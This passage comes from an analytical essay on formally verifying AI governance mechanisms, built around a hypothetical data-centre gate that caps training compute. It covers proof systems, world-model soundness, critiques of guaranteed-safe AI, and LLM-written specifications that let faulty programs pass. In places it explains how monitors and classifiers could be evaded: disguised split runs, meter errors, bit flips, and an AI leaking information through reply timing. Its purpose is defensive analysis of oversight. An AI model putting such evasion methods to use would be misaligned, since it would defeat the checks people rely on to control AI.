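Liang and colleagues address part of this problem by having the developer commit to a model before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. An auditor of the gate could choose a thousand split training runs and demand proof of how many the classifier recognises. That would replace the 90% detection rate assumed earlier with a measured one, even though the model stays secret. This test would still miss a backdoor whose marker the auditor doesn't know, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a general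 guarantee of safety.

An operator can sometimes prove a property for all inputs. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. For the gate, leaving the account name out of x would be a simpler way to rule out favouritism by name, but the operator might still recognise its friends by some pattern in their jobs.

### What the proofs cost

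Proofs are slow to produce because they must cover every multiplication in the network, and cryptographic arithmetic is much slower than the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips are built for. In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). *DiFR* (2025) still judged such proofs impractical, citing an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes newer systems that prove a whole generated sequence at once.

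Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports one of the largest improvements. His system proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. He also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for a 400.7-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens covered per second of proving | Size of one proof | Hides the weights? |
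|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion | 111 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the hardware differs and so do the claims proved. Sable's proof covers every token of a reply. By default, FlashProve's covers the model's computation over a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the next token. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim, from a blog post without peer review, of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Proving has become much faster in two years, but Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a sequence as to compute it.

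Checking a proof takes much less time than producing one. One processor core checks Sable's 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds. For the audits that Liang and colleagues propose, checking takes less than half a second and proving takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test. They estimated the proving time for a complete proof by adding up separate measurements of its parts, made with artificial inputs.

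These speeds could be enough for the gate. Its classifier would probably be far smaller than a leading language model, and a training job that will run for days can wait a few minutes for a proof. Even a fortyfold slowdown would be very expensive for an enforcement system that had to screen every reply from a popular chatbot.

Keeping a model secret also limits how the proofs can be used. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. A gate handling a thousand jobs a day would reach that number in 20 days. He therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

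The proof also requires exact arithmetic, so Solberg replaced the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This prevents the rounding tricks described earlier, provided the operator runs that version. Its most likely next word matched the original model's only 86.3% of the time, though two similar models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests after conversion. An operator would have to measure the gate's detection rate again after converting its model.

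### Checking a sample instead

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the operator's work from minutes to milliseconds by proving much less. The operator commits to the value of every neuron. The checker picks an output neuron at random, recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the test until it reaches the input. The checker follows a path because two different models often agree in their early layers, so testing isolated neurons could easily miss that the operator had switched models.

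In experiments, the test always caught a substituted model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge the values failed. These results cover only the attacks that were tried, so they are much weaker than a proof that no attack works. The method also reveals the values and weights it samples, so it offers less secrecy.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) combines the two approaches by giving full cryptographic proofs for a random sample of layers. Its largest test was a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. If an operator falsified one layer of that model and the checker sampled eight, the chance of detection would be 10%.

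Sampling works best against an operator that cheats often. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a false verdict, an operator that falsifies a hundred verdicts has a 99% chance of being caught. An operator that falsifies only one verdict, to let a forbidden training run through, has a 95% chance of escaping detection. A heavy penalty might still deter a company, but perhaps not a government that badly wants that run.

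Another method that takes little computation is to have two parties run the same classifier. If their verdicts differ, they compare intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they disagree, and so on. Finding the first disputed step in a million-step computation takes about 20 comparisons, and a referee can then recompute that step. This works if at least one party is honest, but the operator has to share the secret weights with the other party, perhaps a regulator.

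### Certificates for single actions

The certificates of validity that Gabbay proposed in June 2026 avoid the work of proving a neural network's computation, because they cover only the agent's action, not how it arrived at that action. Gabbay translates the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

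The gate's rule is that a job needs a permit or must fit under the limit, and that the total c must match the true total T. Let p be 1 for a job with a permit and 0 otherwise, and let R be 0 if c + r ≤ L and 1 otherwise. The rule becomes

(p − 1)² × R + (c − T)² = 0

Suppose L is 100 and c and T are both 70. A job of 30 units without a permit gives 0 and passes. A job of 31 units gives 1 and fails, but would pass with a permit. If the operator understates c as 40, the second term is 900 and the job fails regardless of its size. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the result is 0 without revealing the customer's total or the size of the job.

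Here the policy is public and the data are secret. This suits the gate's arithmetic but doesn't help with the classifier, because no formula defines the classifier's task.

Gabbay also says that a certificate does not show that the policy was wise, that the program translating it into arithmetic was free of bugs, or that the proof system's settings were correct. He says that mathematics and cryptography alone cannot close the gap between the formal policy and what people need from it. He gives no proving times and leaves benchmarks to future work.

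### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit and colleagues train a model to convince a fixed checking program that each answer is right. In one example, the model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18, it answers 6 and adds the equation 6 = 18 − 12. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. The equation shows that any number dividing both 12 and 18 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

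For every question, a sound checker will reject a wrong answer from any model, except perhaps with a small probability. But the model's ability to give and prove correct answers is guaranteed only on average over the kind of questions it trained on, so it will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points to another restriction, that people have to design the checker by hand. They can do this for divisors because mathematics defines the right answer.

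For the gate, such a checker could cover only some verdicts. A classifier could support the verdict "same run" by pointing to two jobs where the second starts from exactly the weights the first produced, and the checker would only have to compare two files. That would protect honest customers from false accusations. But a customer who cheats by disguising the weights leaves no exact match, and the classifier has no comparable evidence to offer for "new run", the verdict a cheat wants.

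## Can anyone verify that the world model is faithful?

The theorem about the gate depends on what the world model M assumes about the meters and the customers, even if the proof passes, the right software is running, and a cryptographic proof backs every verdict of the classifier. If M is wrong about either, the theorem's proof may be valid and still not apply to the real data centre.

No proof can remove this dependence. Two data centres could have the same specification, program and proof, even though the meters in one of them are accurate and those in the other miss a fifth of the computation. A proof checker reads only the text, so it would give the same result for both. An engineer could add a description of the meter's circuits and prove from it that the meter is accurate, but the new proof would assume that the real circuits match the description, and someone would eventually have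 to check that by physical measurement.

A single observation can refute M if M does not allow it, but no number of observations can confirm M. Dalrymple's objection to testing AI systems therefore applies to world models too. Still, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing well.

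### Sound models and inexact ones

An inexact model can still support a proof if it is a sound abstraction, meaning that it allows every real behaviour. A proof that covers everything the model allows then covers every real behaviour, even if the model also allows behaviours that never happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by comparing two ways of getting from a real state to a description of the next one. In the first, the world moves one step and someone describes the result in the model's terms. In the second, someone describes the starting state in the model's terms and the model moves one step. The abstraction is sound if the second way allows every result that the first can produce.

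The gate's meter is an example of what can go wrong without soundness. Suppose it undercounts every job by 20%, recording 0.8 units for each unit used. A run with a recorded total of c has then received c/0.8, or 1.25c. The gate keeps c ≤ L, so the true total can reach 1.25L, which is 125 units when L is 100. The proof remains valid because it is about recorded units. Such an error could be innocent. For example, a meter might multiply hours of use by chip speed, and still use the old speed after a software update makes the chips 25% faster.

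A sound model would allow for a job's true use being anywhere from the meter's reading to 1.25 times that reading. The original gate breaks its specification in this model, so the checker would reject its certificate. The operator could repair the gate by stopping each run at 80 recorded units, but if the meter were accurate, honest customers would lose a fifth of their allowance. A model in which the meter might miss any amount of use is also sound, but in that model only a gate that admits no jobs provably keeps the limit.

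### Which models could an outsider audit?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column below applies their levels to an outsider's audit.

| Level | World model | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the program | No stated assumptions |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Its predictions, case by case |
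| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models | Its predictions, and whether it takes established scientific models seriously |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Every assumption, with expert help |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The proof, by machine; the physical laws and measurements, with expert help |
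| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The proof alone |

Level 3 is the lowest level at which outsiders can dispute the assumptions one by one, and a start-up would probably have to hire someone to do it. Language models could draft world models as programs, and Dalrymple and colleagues think the result might reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect making these models predict accurately would be one of the main difficulties.

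They call Level 4 very ambitious. Known physics seems to be completely accurate for the conditions in which today's AI systems operate, so errors in the laws are a small worry. The main obstacle is the immense computation needed to derive a large object's behaviour from those laws. Engineers would have to build the model up in stages, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms, and prove that each stage is sound.

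Level 5 covers the least, although it sounds best. The proof that no label's total exceeds L, whatever jobs arrive, comes close to this level for customers, because it assumes nothing about them. It needs no such assumptions because it only relates the program's inputs to its outputs. A claim about how those outputs affect the world needs a model of the world.

Different parts of one system can be at different levels. The gate's admission program could have a Level 5 proof about arriving jobs, while the model of its meter is at Level 3 or 4 and the model of its customers is weaker. The claim that no real training run exceeds L depends on all three, so an outsider should ask for the level of each.

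### How doubt accumulates

An outsider who can't rule out errors in M might try to estimate how often they occur. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. Suppose that the system provably keeps to its specification in M for n steps, and that M is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then keeps to its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

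This ε covers only the world model and only a single step, unlike the ε in the earlier bound δ + ε, which covered four links.

Suppose each job is one step and the gate handles a thousand jobs a day. With ε = 0.001, the assurance for one day is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With ε = 0.000001, it is about 99.9% for one day but only about 69% for a year, which is 365,000 steps.

The rule assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that M has been right so far. If ε is only the overall error rate at each step, and errors may depend on one another in any way, the best an outsider can do is add up the risks, which gives 1 − nε. This is zero for ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps. The rule can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every error in M as a violation, although many would do no harm.

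Small values of ε are also hard to establish. After N trials without an error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is below one in a million would therefore take about three million jobs without an error, or about eight years at the gate's pace, and somebody would have to check each job against a measurement more trusted than the meter.

Even those eight years of data would be of little use against a customer who looks for M's errors. Suppose the meter fails to count jobs that use an unusual number format, which appears in one ordinary job in two million. The records would probably look excellent, but a customer who discovers the flaw can use that format every time, and for that customer's jobs ε is 1. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument against relying on tests of AI systems, since an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous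 inputs. The same argument applies equally to estimates of ε from ordinary data.

This can happen without malice. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers learn that such cars always give way, and drive more aggressively around them, the million miles are no longer good evidence that the cars are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will create new situations, so engineers should assume that conditions will change.

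### Proofs that held while systems failed

Wi-Fi is a well-known case of a security proof that held even though the system turned out to be open to attack. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* described a way to read the network's traffic. The attack doesn't reveal the key or contradict the proof.

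The device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits, which it computes from the key and a packet counter. The same key and counter value must never occur together twice. The attack makes them do so:

1. The attacker blocks the last of the four messages. The access point assumes that its previous message got lost and sends it again.
2. The device receives that message a second time, installs the same key again and sets the counter back to its starting value.
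3. The device encrypts new packets with streams it has already used. If the attacker can guess the contents of one packet, they can work out its stream and use it to read another packet.

The 2005 model included the messages but not the step in which the device installs the key, so nobody could have used it to check what happens when a device installs a key twice. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a more detailed model that includes key installation, and proved the repaired protocol secure in that model.

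Processor timing has caused a similar problem for verified operating systems. seL4's developers proved in 2013 that the kernel can stop information from flowing between programs that should stay apart. Their model covers what a program reads from memory but not how long the reading takes. A real processor reads data much faster from its cache, a small memory, than from main memory. If one program's secret determines which data it loads, those loads may push another program's data out of the cache. The second program can time its own reads and learn something about the secret. David Cock and colleagues measured leaks of this kind on seL4 in *The Last Mile* (2014). The developers had stated that their proof excluded timing, but someone who heard only that the kernel provably isolates programs would not know that.

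Hardware can also break assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In a "Rowhammer" attack, for example, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Suppose the gate has stored c = 70, which is 1000110 in binary. If the leading bit flips, c becomes 6, and the gate will admit another 94 units. This brings the run's total to 164, even though the proven program executed every instruction correctly.

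An auditor could have read each of these models line by line and found every line reasonable, because the flaws were omissions. This limits what a Level 3 audit can achieve. The attack on the Wi-Fi handshake came twelve years after the proof about it, and the standard was public and in use around the world throughout that time.

### The dispute over physical guarantees

Critics have argued that such omissions make guarantees about the physical world unattainable. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that any guarantee will concern only a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that bugs would not cause the software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a short circuit in the lander's computer. Ammann answered several critics, including Dickson,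 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a sound model is enough. A model can be correct that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Dickson objects that a proof would need complete data about the world's starting state. Ammann similarly replies that only a model that predicts one exact future needs that much data.

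Nobody can assign a probability to some uncertainties, such as whether customers will find a trick that lowers the classifier's 90% detection rate. Ammann's solution is to prove that the specification holds for a whole set of models. If the detection rate might be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the bound has to hold at 60%. In the earlier example, a customer had to get four jobs past the classifier. At a 90% detection rate, the chance of this is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. At 60%, it is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, if the classifier's mistakes are still independent. The guarantee is about 250 times weaker, but it holds for any detection rate in that range.

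In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to convince people that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification for software, but for AI he would rather people list the threats directly and explain why each one is or isn't a problem. The two approaches overlap, since one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples includes a list of what attackers can and cannot do in its world model.

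Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A rival's engineers can then test an assumption such as "the meter misses at most 20%". But they won't find an assumption in the model if nobody knew they were making it, as with the Wi-Fi handshake.

In the discussion below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that anyone could build models that were both sound and tight enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration project. That seems too pessimistic for machines, since engineers routinely design for the worst case within a stated tolerance, as in the gate that stops at 80 recorded units. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.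 Those figures support engineering models in general, but they come from counting collapses, not from proofs. Bridges also don't have to withstand someone searching for errors in the engineer's calculations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI could be dangerous only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, and that would require an accurate model. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a verifier's model has to include every plan that might work, while an attacker's only has to be good enough to find one that does. People also may not be able to read a model inside an AI system.

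### The example of DNA synthesis

The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds criticised Tegmark and Omohundro for proposing that the products of such machines should have to be proved safe for humans. He thought this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

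Omohundro replied below Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much narrower than proving that the DNA is harmless, and it answers the objection because the proof doesn't depend on biology, and software can compare a sequence with a list exactly. Outsiders would have to trust the board's judgement about what belongs on the list, and researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new.

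Ammann defended a more ambitious version. She suggests that one could show a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and proving that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating a whole body. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a conservative model. The proof would be sound for infection, but it wouldn't rule out a sequence that codes for a toxin that acts without entering a cell, or for a virus that destroys crops. The machine would need further models before anyone could call its products safe. Ammann says that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities.

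### Limits on specifying harm

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Robin Young of the University of Cambridge argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. If Young is right, no improvement in the world model would let a proof cover everything people mean by the word.

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach does not always need a complete definition. They suggest conservative rules that are sufficient but not necessary for safety, and limited rules for particular dangers. The gate's limit L is a limited rule, since nobody has to define harm to add up units of computation. This reply to Young's objection works as long as operators claim no more than the limited rule provides. The objection does apply to statements like Dalrymple's sample specification, which limits the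 chance that someone comes to harm.

Young also uses a result from complexity theory. According to *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), a system that checks whether its own reading of a set of rules is consistent faces an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. The paper concludes that a system which responds quickly to complicated rules cannot be checking them completely. But the result concerns the worst case, and a quick answer may mean that the case was easy. The SAT problems described earlier are also NP-complete, and solvers handle many large ones. The result is a good reason to doubt a chatbot that claims to have checked its answer against a long list of principles, but it is less relevant to a gate whose specification people have already written in logic and whose checker receives a finished proof.

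Young's alternative is a physical limit that holds whatever the software does. For a data centre, this could be the electricity supply. If a building can draw at most one megawatt, and its chips perform at most 10¹² operations per joule, it needs at least eleven days to perform 10²⁴ operations, however its customers disguise their jobs. This bound also depends on a world model, but one with only two numbers. Inspectors can measure the power limit, but they would have to update the efficiency figure when better chips arrive.

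### Watching for errors while the system runs

Since nobody can establish in advance that M is sound, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a run-time monitor that compares sensor readings with what M allows. If they conflict, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor shuts the system down or switches to a simpler backup.

The gate could compare its meter with the building's electricity use. Suppose power readings reveal the amount of computation to within 5%. If the meter undercounts every job by 20%, the discrepancy will show soon after the jobs start, and the gate can stop admitting more jobs before any run gets far past its limit. But if the meter undercounts only one customer's jobs by 20%, and those jobs use 1% of the building's computation, the total is off by 0.2%, which is too little to notice. To detect that, the operator would need separate sensors for each rack of machines.

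A monitor can also check only the quantities that somebody thought to measure. A program can learn a secret by timing its memory reads while every value in seL4's proof remains as predicted. An alarm may also come too late, because the gate can refuse the next job but can't take back a trained model that a customer has already downloaded.

A backup controller also reduces how far ahead M has to be right. In one design Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover the system over at least the next two steps. This makes each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates. With ε = 0.001, a two-step guarantee holds with probability 99.8%, and 500 of these in a row hold with probability 37%, as before. Short guarantees reduce the overall risk only if the monitor catches errors between them, or people correct the model.

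A proof relative to M holds only if M is faithful, and run-time monitoring can check part of that condition. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He is right if the guarantee is unconditional, but a proof relative to M is not. Ammann gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in a simulation. The engineers could not model exactly how the ball meets the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but its error has no proven limit. A monitor could detect when the real ball departed from the simulated one and switch to a backup. This seems sensible for a machine whose errors show up in measurements and cause little damage before the switch.

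### Customers who respond to the model

Unlike physical objects, an enforcement system's customers might read the published world model and look for gaps in it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and note that such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest instead modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

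This works well when the specification doesn't depend on what people intend. For example, the gate's limit on each label holds even if customers may submit any jobs they like. It works badly for the limit on real training runs. If the set includes every possible disguise, customers can always make the pieces of one run look unrelated, so the operator can get a useful bound on the run only by leaving some disguises out. Engineers who leave out a meter error of more than 20% can point to tests and to the way the meter works, and the meter won't change its behaviour in response. When they leave out a disguise, they are betting that no customer will think of it, and customers can learn from the published model which disguises to try.

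Ammann largely accepts this limit and does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots. She considers it a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. For example, the electricity demand of a million households is predictable even though one household's is not. Averages are little help to the gate, because a single customer with a new trick is enough to break the rule.

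Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and much broader dangers when they argue that it is important. He added that the two arguments often come from different people. Another participant in the discussion asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like. Someone suggested assuming that an AI can't manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information, and then limiting how often people may use it. Ammann had already proposed a way to make each use reveal at most one bit. The AI must prove that its answer is the only correct one, so it can choose only whether to answer. But the person who suggested the N-bit limit admitted that nobody knows a safe value of N, and that an AI might leak further information through how long it takes to reply.

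The operator could avoid modelling customers by using the earlier rule that counts all jobs without a permit as a single run. Outsiders could then concentrate on the meters, chips and power supply, where conservative models and monitoring have a reasonable chance of working. But a sound model has to allow for customers renting machines elsewhere, and in that model no gate in a single data centre can keep a whole training run below L.

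## Can people tell what a formal specification says?

An honest operator would therefore publish a weaker specification that covers only its own site. Many outsiders would not notice. "No training run exceeds L without a permit" and "the computation this site admits for a run without a permit stays at or below L" sound alike, and a press release could easily swap one for the other. Let u(k, s) be the computation that run k has received at site s without a permit. The first claim adds up all the sites, and the second looks at one:

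for every run k: Σₛ u(k, s) ≤ L

for every run k: u(k, here) ≤ L

If L is 100, a customer who uses 60 units here and 60 elsewhere breaks the first rule but not the second. A proof checker will accept a proof of the second formula regardless of what is in the press release. Publishing a specification therefore helps only people who can read it or have someone they trust to read it for them.

### True statements that rule out very little

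A specification is vacuous if every possible gate satisfies it, including one that admits everything. This can happen when its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose one engineer assumes that the meter's reading m equals a job's true use t, and another, working on a different file, assumes that the meter misses a fifth. The specification becomes

(m = t and m = 0.8t and t > 0) → c + t ≤ L

No job meets all three conditions, and in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever nothing meets its condition. The operator can therefore prove this formula without looking at the gate's program.

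*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports contradictory assumptions of this kind in collections of Lean theorems that researchers use to test AI provers. It also reports statements whose meaning changed because of how Lean subtracts. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean replaces any negative result with 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. An operator might express the limit as L − c ≥ 0, meaning that a run's remaining allowance is never negative. With natural numbers, that formula is true even if L is 100 and c is 500, although it looks equivalent to c ≤ L to anyone who remembers school algebra.

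An incomplete specification rules out some wrong behaviour but not enough. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a function that should find the elements two lists have in common. An AI-written specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists, and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The fix was to replace "if" with "if and only if". The gate needs the same repair:

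the gate admits a job → c + r ≤ L

the gate admits a job ↔ c + r ≤ L

The second formula also requires the gate to admit every job that fits, so it rules out the gate described earlier that rejects every job from the operator's competitors.

Software caught the error that the experts missed. It replaced the outputs in correct input-output pairs with wrong ones and counted how many the specification rejected. Across the whole evaluation, such tests exposed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones. The tests can miss an error if nobody thinks to try a wrong output that would reveal it.

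### How well people read formulas

Researchers in robotics and AI often recommend formal specifications, saying that people can read them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, which is used for statements about what happens over time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran an experiment.

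In one study, 62 adults saw games of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each game came with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited the plans blue could make. In this logic, G[0,10] means that something must hold throughout the first ten time steps, and F[0,10] means that it must happen at least once during them. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether some plans that met it would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases after practising with feedback, and earned money for every correct answer.

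Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, which is above the average.

Participants did lean towards answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who read the gate's specification this way would picture the gate stopping an ordinary oversized run and approve the specification, without looking for the split run that gets through.

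The symbols were probably not the main obstacle. People preferred an indented English translation to the raw formula or a decision tree, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The formulas were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols, whereas Philipp's specifications run to thousands of lines. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right.

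This was one low-stakes experiment, and the task was new to everybody. A regulator's specialist with several weeks and good software should do much better. But the rules of the game were simple, every question had a definite answer, and nobody had written the specifications to mislead.

Training helped more clearly in a study of linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic in that experiment. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used this logic before. The project began after two members of the team heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic, which nobody else noticed even though the audience knew something about it.

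| Group | Errors when translating formulas into English | Errors when translating English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", written G. Suppose the rule is that whenever a run has used up its allowance, the gate refuses its next job. The correct formula is G(used up → refuse). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment, when the run has used nothing, so it is true of any gate. Half of the students in the 2021 group also misread "until". In this logic, "the job waits until an official reviews it" is true only if an official eventually reviews the job, while in ordinary English it can be true even if the job waits for ever.

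An error rate of 15% among researchers is too high to rely on a single reader, but several independent readers would catch many of these mistakes. They would be less likely to catch a mistake they all tend to make, such as reading "until" in its everyday sense.

### When AI writes the specification

People found writing formulas harder than reading them, and AI systems now do much of the writing. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls this task intent formalisation, which means turning what a person wants into statements that a computer can check. But only that person can say whether the statements are right. If someone asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the correct result could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and a prover can work equally well with either interpretation.

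AI-written specifications can be useful. Lahiri reports a test on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects. Language models wrote statements about what a function should return, and these caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. But models have trouble when they see a faulty program and its intended purpose together, as they would if an operator asked an AI to specify a gate it had already built.

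In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write specifications for 903 faulty C programs. They gave the models each program and a description of what it should do, without mentioning that the program was wrong. Because the programs were faulty, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Each model produced valid specifications that passed the researchers' faithfulness tests for only about a quarter of the programs.

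Most of the other specifications contained errors that made them useless, or were too complicated to classify. The dangerous ones let a faulty program pass: 33 of the 727 well-formed specifications from GPT-5.5 and 83 of the 490 from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. More than half of these repeated the program's mistake. If the gate's program wrongly resets a run's total when training resumes, an AI could write the reset into the rule, and the proof would still succeed. Verifier feedback improved the results overall, but it can also push a model towards describing the faulty program. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, so they might do better with it on.

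A high verification rate can also hide a missing specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no statement about what the result should be, and only 1.9% referred to a definition in a separate specification. For most of the accepted programs, the verifier had established properties such as termination, but not that the program gave the right answer. The method's example prompt also had no statements about the result, so the finding is less about the model's ability than about how little a high verification rate can establish.

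Vempaty and colleagues then measured their own system, which rejects any program whose proof does not refer to the specification. On two sets of programming tasks, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could faulty translation between languages or wrong tests. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), researchers inspected a small sample of verified programs by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

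People make similar mistakes even when they are careful. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into formal statements and reviewed the results. AI systems then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. For another seven, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption the theorem needed. Mathematicians state theorems far more precisely than legislators state rules, so a 22% error rate after review is a reason for caution when formalising laws. The audit also shows that AI can be good at checking formal statements, though an outsider would want to choose which AI does the checking rather than accept the operator's choice.

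### Restating the theorem

One remedy is to restate the theorem in simpler words and have a machine check the restatement. In the method Hickey used for his chain from application to silicon, AI agents deliver a program, a specification S, a proof, and a restatement S′ of the specification in simpler vocabulary. Lean's kernel checks a proof that S implies S′, so a reader who understands S′ may believe less than the agents proved, but not more.

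This would prevent the swap in the press release. The kernel would accept the restatement "no run receives 150 units at this site" because it follows from "u(k, here) ≤ 100 for every run k", but it would reject "no run receives 150 units anywhere", which doesn't follow.

The agents also write adversarial tests to check that the proof rules something out. For the gate, a good test would replace the program with one that admits every job and check whether the theorem still holds. If the theorem were L − c ≥ 0 in natural numbers, it would still hold, which would show that the formula is vacuous. Readers can also question the agents, for example by asking them to expand a definition or drop an assumption, and get answers that the kernel has checked.

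The words in a restatement can still mislead. If S defines a "run" as all the jobs with the same label from the classifier, the kernel will accept "no run receives more than 100 units at this site", but most readers will think of real training runs. The AI also chooses what to restate, so readers rely on it not to leave out the awkward parts, even though they don't have to trust it on whether the restatement follows. Hickey acknowledges that no kernel can check whether the specification is what a person wants or whether the reader has understood what was proved. His evidence comes from one reader, himself, a specialist in formal methods.

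### Controlled English

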